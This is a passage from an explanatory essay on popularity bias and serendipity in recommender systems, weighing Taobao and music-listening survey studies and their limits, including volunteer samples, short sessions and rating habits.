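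This is a good reply to the objection, but it justifies only a limited test for each user, not a permanent push towards unpopular items. If the service runs the test with new songs it has little data on, a listener may reject them because they are bad or badly matched, and the service will wrongly infer that the listener dislikes obscure music. Unpopular songs that already have devoted fans among similar listeners would make a fairer test.

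A service can also ask users how adventurous they are. Carnovalini, Rodà and Wiggins (2025), in *Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, suggest that systems should control popularity explicitly and adapt it to how adventurous each user is. The Taobao data suggest that this trait is hard to infer from behaviour. Chen and colleagues added answers from a ten-question curiosity test to their best scores, which barely changed the correlation with pleasant surprise. The correlation fell from about 0.72 to 0.57 when they instead estimated curiosity from the variety of products a person had clicked.

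### What surveys miss

The surveys covered very short experiences. Taobao users judged one product, and participants in Ungruh and colleagues' study judged three lists of song previews. A list of unfamiliar songs may be refreshing once and tiring after a month, or the songs may become favourites with repeated listening, and a single session isn't enough to tell which.

Participants were also volunteers. Taobao attracted them with a prize draw, and about 69% of those in the satisfaction analysis were women. Ungruh and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and classified 19 participants as niche listeners, 21 as having mixed tastes and none as mainstream. People who mostly play hits are the most likely to dislike an obscure list, so their absence could make less popular music look more acceptable than it is. Hu and colleagues found that active and less active viewers respond differently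 to small creators, which is another reason not to generalise from volunteers.

Some people also give higher ratings to everything. In *User Bias in Beyond-Accuracy Measurement of Recommendation Algorithms*, Wang and Chen (2021) examined this habit in the Taobao survey when they compared groups by age, gender and personality. A higher satisfaction score in one group may reflect how its members use the scale rather than how well the recommender serves them.

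These weaknesses can carry over into newer methods. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the Taobao and MovieLens answers as the standard for judging whether language models can stand in for human users. A model that matched those answers perfectly would be reproducing the first impressions of people who volunteered for a survey in the late 2010s.

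Users' ratings can also differ from their behaviour. Taobao users were about equally satisfied with the recommenders aimed at relevance and novelty, yet 6.1% of those who got the novelty recommendations clicked the product again that day, compared with 1.0% of those who got the relevance ones. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the recommendations had caused these clicks. The serendipity recommender, which had the most return visits, used the order of people's recent clicks and got the highest ratings for timeliness, so it may partly have found products that people were already about to look for.
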